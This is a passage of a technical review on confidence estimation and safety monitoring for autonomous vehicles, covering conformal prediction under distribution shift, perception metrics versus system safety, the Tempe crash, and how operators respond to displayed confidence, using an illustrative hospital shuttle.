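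Detectors can also fail to react when the system is in danger. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car with a learned model that predicted what would happen next. They added a slippery zone, absent from the training data, in which the car went 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. An existing detector measured disagreement among an ensemble of predictors. Its score barely changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. The predictors agreed because they had all learned the same wrong speed.

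The same detector had the opposite problem with a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. It classed so many states as unfamiliar that the arm kept retreating and often stalled. When Cao and Bansal altered the conditions, the arm had the fewest failures with this detector, but it left many tasks unfinished.

According to the US National Science Foundation grant description *Confidently Safe Autonomy Under Anomalies*, researchers have found only a vague correlation between how severe an anomaly is and whether the system becomes unsafe. The project aims to establish a more precise connection by 2028, with tests on small racing cars and underwater vehicles. Until then, a detector's alarm is a reason for the shuttle to slow down, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the shuttle is safe.

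### Widening the bounds for a limited shift

If engineers know roughly how far conditions might move, they can widen the bounds in advance. One way to measure the shift is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any one event. If the distance is 0.05, an error that exceeds the threshold 5% of the time in the calibration data can exceed it at most 10% of the time in operation. For a target miss rate ε and a distance D, the engineers can therefore calibrate for

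ε − D

instead of ε. With a target of 10% and a distance of 0.08, they calibrate for a 2% miss rate. That takes at least 49 examples instead of nine, and it produces wider bounds.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* reports an experiment with shifted conditions in which only the widened bound reached its 80% coverage target. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to drone swarms, including swarms in which one drone deliberately ignores the common control strategy. They concede that engineers often don't know the exact size of the shift beforehand. The shuttle's engineers would have to guess D, because nobody can measure the distance between the shuttle's summer records and a snowfall it has never driven in.

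Real shifts may also be too large for the method, which works only if the distance D is smaller than ε. Lin and colleagues estimated D for two simulated cars with a 10% target (ε = 0.1). It was between 0.17 and 0.45 in altered conditions and about 0.15 even in familiar ones, though estimation error may account for part of the 0.15.

Another method gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. For the shuttle, it would count each night frame more heavily as the evenings get darker. The method requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such quantities are hard to evaluate, especially for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, and that this has limited practical use.

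### Adaptive conformal prediction

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the size of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed to correct the threshold after every prediction. Let ε be the target miss rate and εₜ the rate for which the method calibrates at step t. Let mₜ be 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. The update is

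εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − mₜ)

where γ is the step size. With a target and start of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 0.100 to 0.055, which makes the next set larger. A correct set raises the rate by only 0.005, so it takes nine correct sets to cancel one miss.

For any sequence of data, the average miss rate over T steps satisfies

|average miss rate − ε| ≤ (max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

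With these settings, the right-hand side is 0.95/(0.05T), or 19/T. After 1,000 steps, the average miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of the target. After 20 steps, the bound is 95 points, which allows any miss rate from 0 to 100%.

The proof also gives a tighter limit on too many misses, which matter more for safety than too few. If εₜ falls below zero, the set becomes unlimited and contains every possible answer, so the next step can't be a miss. This keeps εₜ from ever falling below −γ. Adding up the updates then gives

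number of misses ≤ εT + (ε₁ + γ)/γ

which here is 0.1T + 3. The table assumes that the shuttle makes ten predictions a second.

| Steps | Time | General bound on the average | Most misses possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 seconds | 95 points | 5 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 19 points | 13 |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 1.9 points | 103 |

If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 18 metres ahead, the shuttle has about two seconds, or 20 time steps, before it reaches them. The guarantee allows five misses in those 20 steps, and the first three can come in a row. The method then produces an unlimited set, which means only that the pedestrian could be anywhere. The sensible response is to stop, but the shuttle has already travelled 2.4 metres in the 0.3 seconds that have passed. A larger step size would make the method react faster, but the sets would also swing more between too small and too large. More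 recent work, such as *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), aims to speed up the response.

The long-run miss rate can also meet its target when the prediction sets are useless. A method that gave a set containing every possible value nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would have a miss rate of exactly 10%.

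Gibbs and Candès tested their method on share prices and on votes from about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west. With a fixed threshold, coverage fell well below the 90% target when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method stayed close to it. These are convenient tests because the true answer becomes available after every prediction. If the shuttle predicts where a pedestrian will be in half a second, it can check half a second later, as long as it still detects her. If it labels her a signpost, it may never receive the correct label. Gibbs and Candès list delayed answers as an open problem.

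Cao and Bansal apply the adaptive rule to an error the robot can observe, the difference between the state its learned model predicted and the state inferred from the new camera image. At each step, their software uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction and judges safety by the worst state within that radius. When the simulated car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, and the software steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

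They also ran 480 hardware trials in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The trials replayed recorded throws, some of which had originally missed. When the researchers fed the model delayed images, their method rescued twice as many failed throws as the best alternative. The method took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the alternatives but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

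Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method reacts only after errors appear and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The method uses a calibration set to limit the radius, and its coverage guarantee assumes that new runs are exchangeable with that set. If the set contains no recovery movements, the robot breaks this assumption when it makes one.

### A monitor that keeps learning

Wider bounds make up for bad predictions but cause more false alarms. Lin and colleagues therefore combined adaptive conformal prediction with incremental learning, which improves the predictions themselves. Their monitor forecasts a vehicle's next five steps, computes the predicted safety margin, and raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than the adaptive bound. When a forecast is badly wrong, the software saves the episode. It later sorts the saved episodes into clusters and trains a new predictor for each.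 During operation, it uses the predictor whose cluster best matches the vehicle's recent movements, so it still uses the old predictor in familiar conditions.

They tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles with neural-network controllers. The first was a small F1Tenth racing car that used 21 laser beams to navigate a square of hallways. The researchers removed three or five of the beams, or added noise to the measurements. The second was a race car on a two-lane track. It had trained with one other vehicle and now met up to five. The table shows the share of safety violations that each monitor predicted and the share of its alarms that were correct, in the most severe version of each shift.

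| Monitor | Caught: 5 beams missing | Caught: heavy noise | Caught: 5 vehicles | Correct alarms: 5 beams missing | Correct alarms: heavy noise | Correct alarms: 5 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 48% | 79% | 82% | 100% | 97% | 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 79% | 67% |
| Bounds for a limited shift | 45% | 63% | 77% | 87% | 87% | 71% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% | 96% | 97% | 92% | 61% | 54% |
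| Adaptive conformal with learning | 94% | 98% | 98% | 76% | 79% | 59% |

The full monitor caught the most violations in all three conditions. With five beams missing, it also warned an average of 4.75 steps ahead, out of a possible five, compared with about 3.1 for adaptive conformal prediction alone. The adaptive bound did not improve detection in that condition, where it caught the same 56% of violations as the ordinary bound, so the improvement came from learning. Learning couldn't have helped the first time the car lost its beams, though, because the software has to collect its mistakes before it can train on them.

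Ordinary conformal prediction lost much of its coverage under these shifts. For the small car, coverage fell from 92% in familiar conditions to 72% under heavy noise, against a target of 90%. For the race car, it was only 83% even in familiar conditions and fell to 64% with five other vehicles. Bounds for a limited shift should be wider than the ordinary ones, yet they covered only 41% of cases for the small car in familiar conditions. This suggests a problem with how the researchers applied that method, so its row in the table shouldn't count as evidence against it.

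The biggest simplification is that the monitor receives the exact positions of the vehicle and every obstacle, so missing beams affect the car's controller but not its monitor. On the shuttle, snow on the lens could affect both. The guarantee is also modest. Lin and colleagues used a step size of 0.005, which limits misses to 0.1T + 21 over T steps. For the small car's longest run, 200 steps, this allows 41 misses, or about 20%.

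### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee in this field depends on assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. It labelled each assumption with one or more subjects.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The model, such as how it simplifies the system and whether it is accurate | 53.8% |
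| External constraints, such as other road users, faults, or the simulators and risk maps that engineers rely on | 19.0% |
| Physical matters, such as starting positions, timing and the limits of the brakes | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, but few papers stated what it required of the sensors and detectors. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, and the papers usually treated a network as just another part of the model. Li and colleagues note that page limits may explain some of these gaps, and that their sample covers research papers, not deployed systems.

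The review criticizes researchers for rarely stating the assumptions in a testable form, but it doesn't count how many a system could check during operation. Assumptions vary greatly in how easily they can be checked, if at all, as some of those for the shuttle show.

| Assumption | Can the shuttle check it while driving? |
|---|---|
| At least eight of any ten camera frames arrive | Yes, by counting them |
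| The road has enough grip to brake at 4 m/s² | Partly, from how it slowed at earlier stops |
| The detector locates people to within a metre | Only by comparison with another sensor |
| Conditions resemble the calibration data | Only after many separate observations |

Suppose a shift raises the rate at which the sets miss pedestrians from 10% to 30%. If the shuttle raises an alarm after five or more misses among 20 separate pedestrians, it will detect the shift about 75% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time when nothing has changed. On a quiet evening, the shuttle might take an hour to encounter 20 pedestrians.

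Defenders of these methods argue that a guarantee with stated assumptions is better than none. The shuttle may have to drive in its first snow with or without a guarantee on its confidence estimate. If a clean lens is a stated assumption, the engineers know to inspect the lens, which they couldn't learn from a raw score of 0.91.

Critics reply that the assumptions fail in the cases that cause accidents. In the Tempe crash, for instance, recalibration couldn't have supplied the label that the software lacked. An average miss rate also doesn't show which predictions are wrong. A shuttle that makes ten predictions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. At a 10% miss rate, 28,800 of them can be wrong, and those could include every prediction that matters for safety.

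The critics are right about sudden dangers, because no method described here offers a useful guarantee for the first two seconds of an unfamiliar situation. The defenders are more convincing about changes that develop over minutes or months, such as a dirty lens, a wet evening or a new season, because errors build up soon enough for an adaptive method to widen its bounds and for the engineers to restrict the service. The shuttle should therefore use adaptive confidence to decide how fast to drive this evening, and leave emergency braking to the distance rule.

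### Field data that would settle it

Lin and colleagues worked in simulators, and Cao and Bansal worked in simulators and a laboratory, so their results can't show how often confidence estimates fail on real roads. To find out, operators would have to log every estimate with the raw sensor data, and people would then have to establish what was really there. The logs would need to cover the first encounters with each new condition, before anyone retrained the system.

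Researchers should group the records by condition, for example all first drives in snow, whether or not anything went wrong. They could then compare the actual miss rate with the stated one and count the false alarms. Crash records alone would be misleading for this comparison because errors help to cause crashes, so even a well-calibrated estimate will have a high miss rate in the seconds before them. Researchers could use the crash records separately to check whether confidence fell early enough for the vehicle to act.

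Fifty separate encounters would be enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 70% with few mistakes. Confirming the 99.9% coverage that an emergency stop may require would take about 3,000 encounters in each condition, all without a miss. Probably only a large fleet could collect that many.

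## Do good component scores show that the system is safe?

Suppose the shuttle's engineers collect that field data and find that the detector's confidence remains reliable in snow. They might still not know how often the shuttle hits people. Some engineers treat a high score on a test set as good evidence about the vehicle's safety, while others, including Zheng and colleagues, want evidence about the whole system. They disagree partly about whether component scores predict what the system does, which experiments can test.

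The usual scores are simple. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Expected calibration error compares its stated confidence with its accuracy. In their standard forms, all of them pool the results from many frames and give every object the same weight. (The shuttle's numbers are still illustrative.)

### Ten frames of one pedestrian

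The shuttle's detector processes ten frames a second and misses a person in 5% of them, so its recall is 95%. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 18 metres ahead and the detector misses him for ten frames in a row, the shuttle reacts a second late and hits him at 4 m/s.

How often this happens depends on whether one miss makes the next more likely. If misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If a person whom the detector misses once stays missed, the chance is 5%. Between these extremes, let r be the chance that a miss follows a miss. Then

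P(ten misses in a row) = 0.05 × r⁹

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Recall | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 95% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 95% | 1 in 52 |
| 100% | 95% | 1 in 20 |

If 40 people a day step out at that distance, the shuttle hits two of them a day in the worst case and one every 700 million years in the best case. Calibration error can't distinguish these cases either, because it doesn't account for which frames show the same person. Real misses tend to persist from frame to frame, because a costume, a deep shadow or a dirty lens changes little in a tenth of a second.

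Recall does put an upper limit on the chance that the detector misses all ten frames. It can't miss all ten more often than it misses any one of them, so the chance is at most 5%. But to get below 1 in 1,000 by this argument alone, the engineers would need a miss rate below 0.1% in every frame.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, give figures for a car approaching a stopped car. Their tracker, the software that links detections over time, loses an object after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. They put the detector's miss rate at about 23% of frames. Fourteen misses in a row would happen once in about 770 million approaches if misses were independent, but in almost one approach in four if they were fully persistent. To avoid choosing between these cases, they assume that every miss causes a crash, which is safe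 but gives a buyer little information about the real crash rate.

### Which object the detector missed

A missed pedestrian in the shuttle's path also lowers recall by the same amount as a missed van at the far end of the car park. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) describes a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects, with 100% precision and 56% recall. One of the four missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course, so the paper's safety metric gives the scene a score of zero. Recall would have been the same if all four had been harmless.

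Their metric starts from ordinary measures of detection quality and lowers the score when the detector misses an object that the vehicle could hit. The reduction depends on the likely impact speed and whether the object is a vehicle or an unprotected person. They compared three detectors on KITTI, a collection of real driving recordings, and on three virtual roads. The table shows the safety score and mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that combines precision and recall. Both run from 0 to 1.

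| Setting | YOLOv3: mAP | YOLOv3: safety | Faster R-CNN: mAP | Faster R-CNN: safety | RRC: mAP | RRC: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Motorway | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Crossing | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Country road | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

On the motorway, YOLOv3 had five times RRC's mAP but a lower safety score. Volk and colleagues explain that RRC detected the fewest objects there but the most objects relevant to a collision. This reversal has little practical value because both safety scores fall in the metric's worst category, "high risk of fatality". The detectors are also old, so the table gives no evidence about current ones.

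The same research group has since published a successor, *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025). It multiplies how urgently the vehicle needs to detect an object by how badly a collision would hurt someone. Urgency depends mainly on the time until the paths meet. For a pedestrian, severity comes from accident statistics on speed and age. The most dangerous object then counts 16 times and the next one four times, so that many good detections can't hide one bad miss.

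In a test of the metric on 159 simulated accident scenes with 4,995 frames, average recall was 95.0% and average precision 99.6%, but the average safety score for objects was 0.70 and the lowest was 0.02. In one scene, the detector missed a car that approached from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

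The scene shows that a detector can have a good F1 score even when a crash is imminent, but the study can't show how often this happens. Gamerdinger and colleagues used only scenes that ended in accidents, and they replaced real detectors with statistical models, which let them create dangerous misses deliberately. They also report that safety scores and ordinary scores agree in most scenes. The new metric is also a component score, because it rates the detector without running a planner, and nobody has shown that its weights of 16 and 4 predict crashes better than other weights would.

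*Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures the greatest distance at which a detector's output exceeds a chosen quality level with a chosen probability. Engineers can compare this distance with the vehicle's stopping distance, which they can't do with an F1 score.

Jiang and colleagues photographed a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test road, at distances from 4 to 250 metres, in daylight, darkness and artificial rain. Their measure, reliable distance, broadly agreed with the standard scores in 11 of 16 experiments. In one of the disagreements, on a rainy night, the detector DyHead had a better F1 score than GLIP (0.53 against 0.45) but a shorter reliable distance (22 metres against 37, averaged over many choices of quality and probability). In another disagreement they highlight, the distances differed by only 10 centimetres.

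### Changing labels in Tempe

In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing how it classified Elaine Herzberg and, with that, the path it predicted for her. Poor visibility doesn't explain the failure well. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

*Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that each new label reset the tracking, so the software didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve round her as if she were stationary. It dropped that plan when the laser scanner's data showed a moving bicycle on a collision course. Uber had also disabled the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically.

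A test that ignores labels would have counted Herzberg as found in every frame with a box round her. A test that checks labels would have recorded the errors, but not that each change of label erased her tracking history, which software needs to estimate speed. A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s moves 15 centimetres between the shuttle's frames, which is easy to confuse with measurement error. Over ten frames he moves 1.35 metres, which is much easier to distinguish from error.

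Suppose two detectors each process three seconds of video of him and mislabel him in ten of the 30 frames. One makes all its errors at the start and is then right for two seconds, which is long enough to measure his speed. The other is wrong in every third frame. If each change of label resets the tracking, the software never records him moving more than 15 centimetres before it starts again. Scattered label errors are therefore dangerous when a tracker resets, even though scattered misses are nearly harmless when a tracker bridges the gaps. A score for the detector alone can't show how dangerous its errors are, because that depends on the software that receives its output.

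Uber changed that software after the crash. Fortune reports that the company told the NTSB its new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. At 40 mph, a car travels about 70 metres in four seconds and can stop in about 23 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s². However, this is Uber's own claim about a crash its engineers had already studied.

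### One detector, four trackers

In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) directly tested how much the later software matters. They argue that the meaning of an uncertainty measure depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

One of their systems warns pilots about vehicles on a runway before landing. A detector draws boxes on images from the aircraft and gives each box a confidence, and a tracker uses these detections to determine which objects exist. Deglurkar and colleagues tested four trackers with the same detector. The baseline tracker used only how often detections arrived, not their confidence. A "naive" tracker used each confidence c directly, through the ratio c/(1 − c). The other two used the average and spread of recent confidences, which one interpreted with a regression and the other with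 a table of past results.

They ran all four on recorded landings from 12 test conditions, then made the images brighter or darker. The last column shows the share of brightness changes at which a tracker's average miss rate stayed below 45%.

| Tracker | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Brightness changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores confidence | 21.7% | 4.8% | 93% |
| Naive | 28.6% | 3.2% | 22% |
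| Regression | 22.7% | 7.5% | 77% |
| Table of past results | 20.4% | 7.9% | 82% |

The detector was the same in every row, so its test scores could not have predicted these differences. The naive tracker missed more objects than the one that ignored confidence. The best use of confidence lowered the miss rate by only 1.3 points and raised the false-positive rate by 3.1 points.

The naive tracker was also the most sensitive to poor calibration, probably because it multiplies its ratios from frame to frame. At a confidence of 0.9 the ratio is 9, and after five frames the product is about 59,000. If the detector is right only 70% of the time, the ratio should be 2.33 and the product about 69. A 20-point calibration error therefore makes the odds about 850 times too high after five frames.

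Deglurkar and colleagues turn this into a method for setting requirements. They sort the detector's output into bands by calibration error, measure how often the system fails in each band, and require that

Σ P(system fails | band) × P(band) < α

where α is the acceptable failure rate for the system. Suppose a tracker fails on 5% of objects when calibration is good and 60% when it is bad. To keep failures below 10%, the detector may be badly calibrated on at most 9% of objects. If a better tracker fails on only 15% of the badly calibrated ones, the limit rises to 50%. The acceptable calibration error is therefore a property of the pair, and a buyer who asks for a low error without naming the tracker may pay for accuracy that the system doesn't need.

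The other system Deglurkar and colleagues tested was driving software that predicts another road user's path, using 12,452 data points from Boston and Singapore. When the prediction was uncertain, one planner kept further from the other road user and another concentrated on staying in lane. The researchers compared each plan with the one the software would have made if it had known the other road user's future path. With one of two uncertainty measures, the avoiding planner left more room than it would have with that knowledge, by about 3 centimetres on average if the distances are in metres. The lane-keeping planner left about 8 centimetres less. But the lane-keeping planner did better on a broader measure of driving that included progress and lane position, so even a system-level score depends on what its designers count. The experiments were also open-loop, meaning that each plan ran without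 new observations, so errors couldn't build up through the vehicle's own movements.

### What a monitor gains and what it costs

A monitor's score can also be misleading. A monitor that flags 90% of the detector's errors might be flagging the harmless ones and stopping the shuttle constantly. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures instead. Safety gain is how much the monitor improves safety, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost.

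Salvi and colleagues used these measures to evaluate a monitor that learns readable rules about when a detector fails, such as on dark city streets at night. They compared it with three standard classifiers and a random monitor on about 2,300 road images. In their version, each measure is a share of all images. Safety gain is the share where the monitor caught a detector error, residual hazard is the share where it missed one, and availability cost is the share it rejected needlessly. They first counted every missed object as an error, then only missed stopped cars that could cause a collision.

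| Monitor | All misses: gain | All misses: hazard left | All misses: availability cost | Dangerous misses: gain | Dangerous misses: hazard left | Dangerous misses: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
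| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Readable rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% | 0.00% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the new monitor increases safety more than other monitors. It had the lowest safety gain of the five and caught none of about 11 dangerous misses. Its availability cost is low because it rarely intervenes, and a monitor that never intervened would have an availability cost of zero. The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses but rejected three quarters of the images, so a car that acted on its rejections would hardly move.

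Salvi and colleagues reply that they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, so a monitor could add little safety. That is plausible for the dangerous misses but hard to accept for misses in general, because about 40% of images still contained one. The figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and remaining hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which doesn't depend on the monitor, but when all misses are counted, the sums range from 40% to 47%.

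Despite their names, these measures still counted images and did not test how a vehicle behaved. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a more direct test, in which researchers replay the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. If the shuttle's monitor rejected a frame 8 metres from a pedestrian, that frame would count as a success in the image test and as a collision in the replay.

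### Three thousand crossings and 275 million miles

The practical argument for component scores is that engineers can test a new detector overnight on the same images as the old one, repeat the test exactly, and compare the result with other teams' results. Crashes are too rare to provide such a quick, repeatable comparison.

The arithmetic is on their side. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need this chance to be at most 5%, so

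n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

By the rule of three, showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 failure-free crossings. A shuttle that meets 40 crossing pedestrians a day would need about 75 days to reach that number. To show that it fails less than once in a million crossings, it would need about 3 million without a failure, which would take about 205 years.

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

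That figure looks less prohibitive now than it did in 2016. By its own count, Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. If each of the 3,791 vehicles it recalled in spring 2026 drives 100 miles a day, together they cover about 138 million miles a year. Evidence about injuries arrives sooner, because injuries are far more common than deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet needs only about 4 million miles without a reported injury.

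Mileage is still a crude measure of safety. A single death raises the required mileage from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Every major software change raises doubt about whether earlier miles still count, and miles driven in Arizona are weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform in snow. A hospital with two shuttles will never collect as much data as a large fleet, so it needs evidence from components as well.

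The same rule limits component tests. If 3,000 frames show only 30 pedestrians, and a pedestrian missed in one frame tends to be missed in the next, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. Even with no misses, 30 trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Engineers can get much of the benefit of both kinds of evidence by counting the shuttle's approaches to pedestrians instead of individual frames. For each recorded pedestrian, they would check whether the detector and tracker together reported the person in time for the shuttle to stop. This test is repeatable, reflects persistent misses, and needs thousands of approaches rather than millions of miles.

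Checks on a component's performance can partly continue in service. Borth, Tiemann and Barbini (2026), in *Meets Expectations*, point out that a scratched lens may delay detection without causing an obvious failure. A vehicle can't count the people it never detected, so they suggest looking back at earlier readings once it has detected someone. If the camera detects a person at 10 metres but didn't do so consistently at 20, where it should have, something is wrong with the system. This check can find late detections but not complete misses, because it requires the vehicle to detect the person eventually.

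### How far simulation helps

A simulator can run 30,000 crossings in a night. If none fails, the rule of three puts the simulated failure rate below 0.01%. For this to say anything about the road, the engineers also need to know how far the two failure rates can differ:

road failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + largest difference between them

If the engineers have checked the simulator against 300 real crossings, all without a failure, those crossings support only the claim that the failure rate on the road is below 1%. Simulating more crossings doesn't improve that figure unless the engineers have other reasons to think the simulator is accurate.

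A simulator that generates misses independently in each frame, at the measured rate of 5%, will almost never produce ten in a row. A shuttle that hits one pedestrian in 20 on the road because its misses come in runs would therefore pass in simulation, however realistic the images look. Engineers should compare the length of runs of misses in simulation with those on the road before they trust the simulator's collision count.

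Simulation is more dependable for comparisons. If the engineers replay the same dangerous crossings with two trackers, an error in the simulated brakes affects both results and may partly cancel out. Simulation is also the only acceptable way to test how the system responds to a child who runs out 8 metres ahead.

### A test of whether scores predict failures

To test this directly, researchers would combine each of perhaps 20 detectors, with a wide range of recall and calibration error, with several planners. They would write down in advance which combinations should be safest according to the component scores. They would then run every combination through the same few thousand approaches in a validated simulator, and repeat a sample on a test track with dummies. They would record collisions and how much stopping distance was left.

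Engineers could reasonably use recall or calibration error as evidence about the vehicle if it ranked the combinations correctly with any planner. The runway results suggest that the rankings will depend too much on the planner. A safety-weighted score might do better, but it would have to pass the same test, including on detectors that weren't used to choose its weights.

Companies with large fleets could answer the question sooner, because they have component scores for every software version and road records for the versions they released. They could check whether versions with better scores had fewer injuries per million miles. But released versions have all passed the company's tests, so their scores may be too similar to show a relationship. The rejected versions would be more informative, but companies can safely test those only in a simulator or on a closed track.

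## Do operators rely on a system more appropriately when it shows its confidence?

A test of the whole shuttle has to include its remote operator, because her choice to stop it or leave it alone also affects who gets hurt. Many engineers would put the system's confidence on her screen. They expect her to watch the shuttle more closely when the number drops and turn to other work when it is high. Sceptics expect her to ignore the number, misread it, or follow it when it is wrong. Experiments can show who is right, as long as they measure the right thing. (The shuttle's numbers are still illustrative.)

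### Two rates to measure

Appropriate reliance depends on how often people accept correct outputs and how often they reject wrong ones. A display clearly helps if it raises one rate without lowering the other. If people accept more outputs of both kinds, correct and wrong, the display has made them more trusting without helping them tell the two apart.

This may not show in the total number of right decisions. Suppose 900 of the shuttle's 1,000 "path clear" outputs are correct, and the engineers add a display that makes the operator trust these outputs more.

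| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs she accepts | 720 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong outputs she rejects | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Right decisions in all | 780 | 850 |
| Cost of her mistakes | 4,180 | 6,090 |

She makes 70 more right decisions, but the harm from her mistakes rises by almost half. The last row assumes that accepting a wrong output does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

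Reported trust is an even worse guide because it can differ from actual reliance, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes in a study of medical AI for lay users. In the driving study *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, an in-vehicle agent asked drivers to take over, and its information was right either always or 67% of the time. When drivers had to ask for details, they complied less with the unreliable agent, but their reported trust didn't change. When the agent volunteered what was happening and why, they complied about equally with the reliable and unreliable agents. These explanations may therefore have made drivers less sensitive to the agent's errors.

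### Pilots and ice

The best evidence for showing operators a system's confidence comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability. The other half saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

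The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the network's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. Reversing matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make a stall worse.

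Fewer stalls are much better evidence of appropriate reliance than higher trust ratings would have been. The result also fits the argument that operators can't use an overall average to decide when to take over. But the experiment had only 15 pilots in each group. All of them were experts who could watch how the aircraft responded and change their minds, which a shuttle operator can't do when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

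### Drivers and unreliable confidence

A confidence display may do harm if the number doesn't match the system's actual reliability. In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts varied the display's accuracy in a driving simulator study of 20 people. When the displayed confidence matched the automation's reliability, people trusted the system more and made more correct decisions about taking over. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have correctly indicated when people made better decisions in this study.

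*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* tested 34 drivers in a moving simulator. The car notified them when its confidence fell, and it sometimes drifted out of its lane. The researchers varied how well the notifications matched the need to take over, whether drivers could see the cause of the drift, and how serious the consequences were.

When notifications matched the need perfectly, fewer drivers responded late. When the match was poor and the cause was hard to see, drivers were least likely to take over before the drift began, and some responded later. The study discusses this as a "cry wolf" effect. Drivers still judged the notifications useful and acceptable in every condition, so a manufacturer relying on customer ratings would have missed the problem.

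The shuttle's displayed confidence is likely to be a poor match for its actual accuracy in the first snow, when the operator will still rely on the display as she learned to on dry afternoons.

### An image classifier that asks for help

Ingram and colleagues (2021) found that showing people an image classifier's confidence in its labels didn't increase their trust, which depended mostly on the classifier's accuracy. This account comes from *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* by Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), who modelled their own experiments on that study. They suspect that the display failed because it used the raw softmax probability, which is often a poor guide to whether a label is right.

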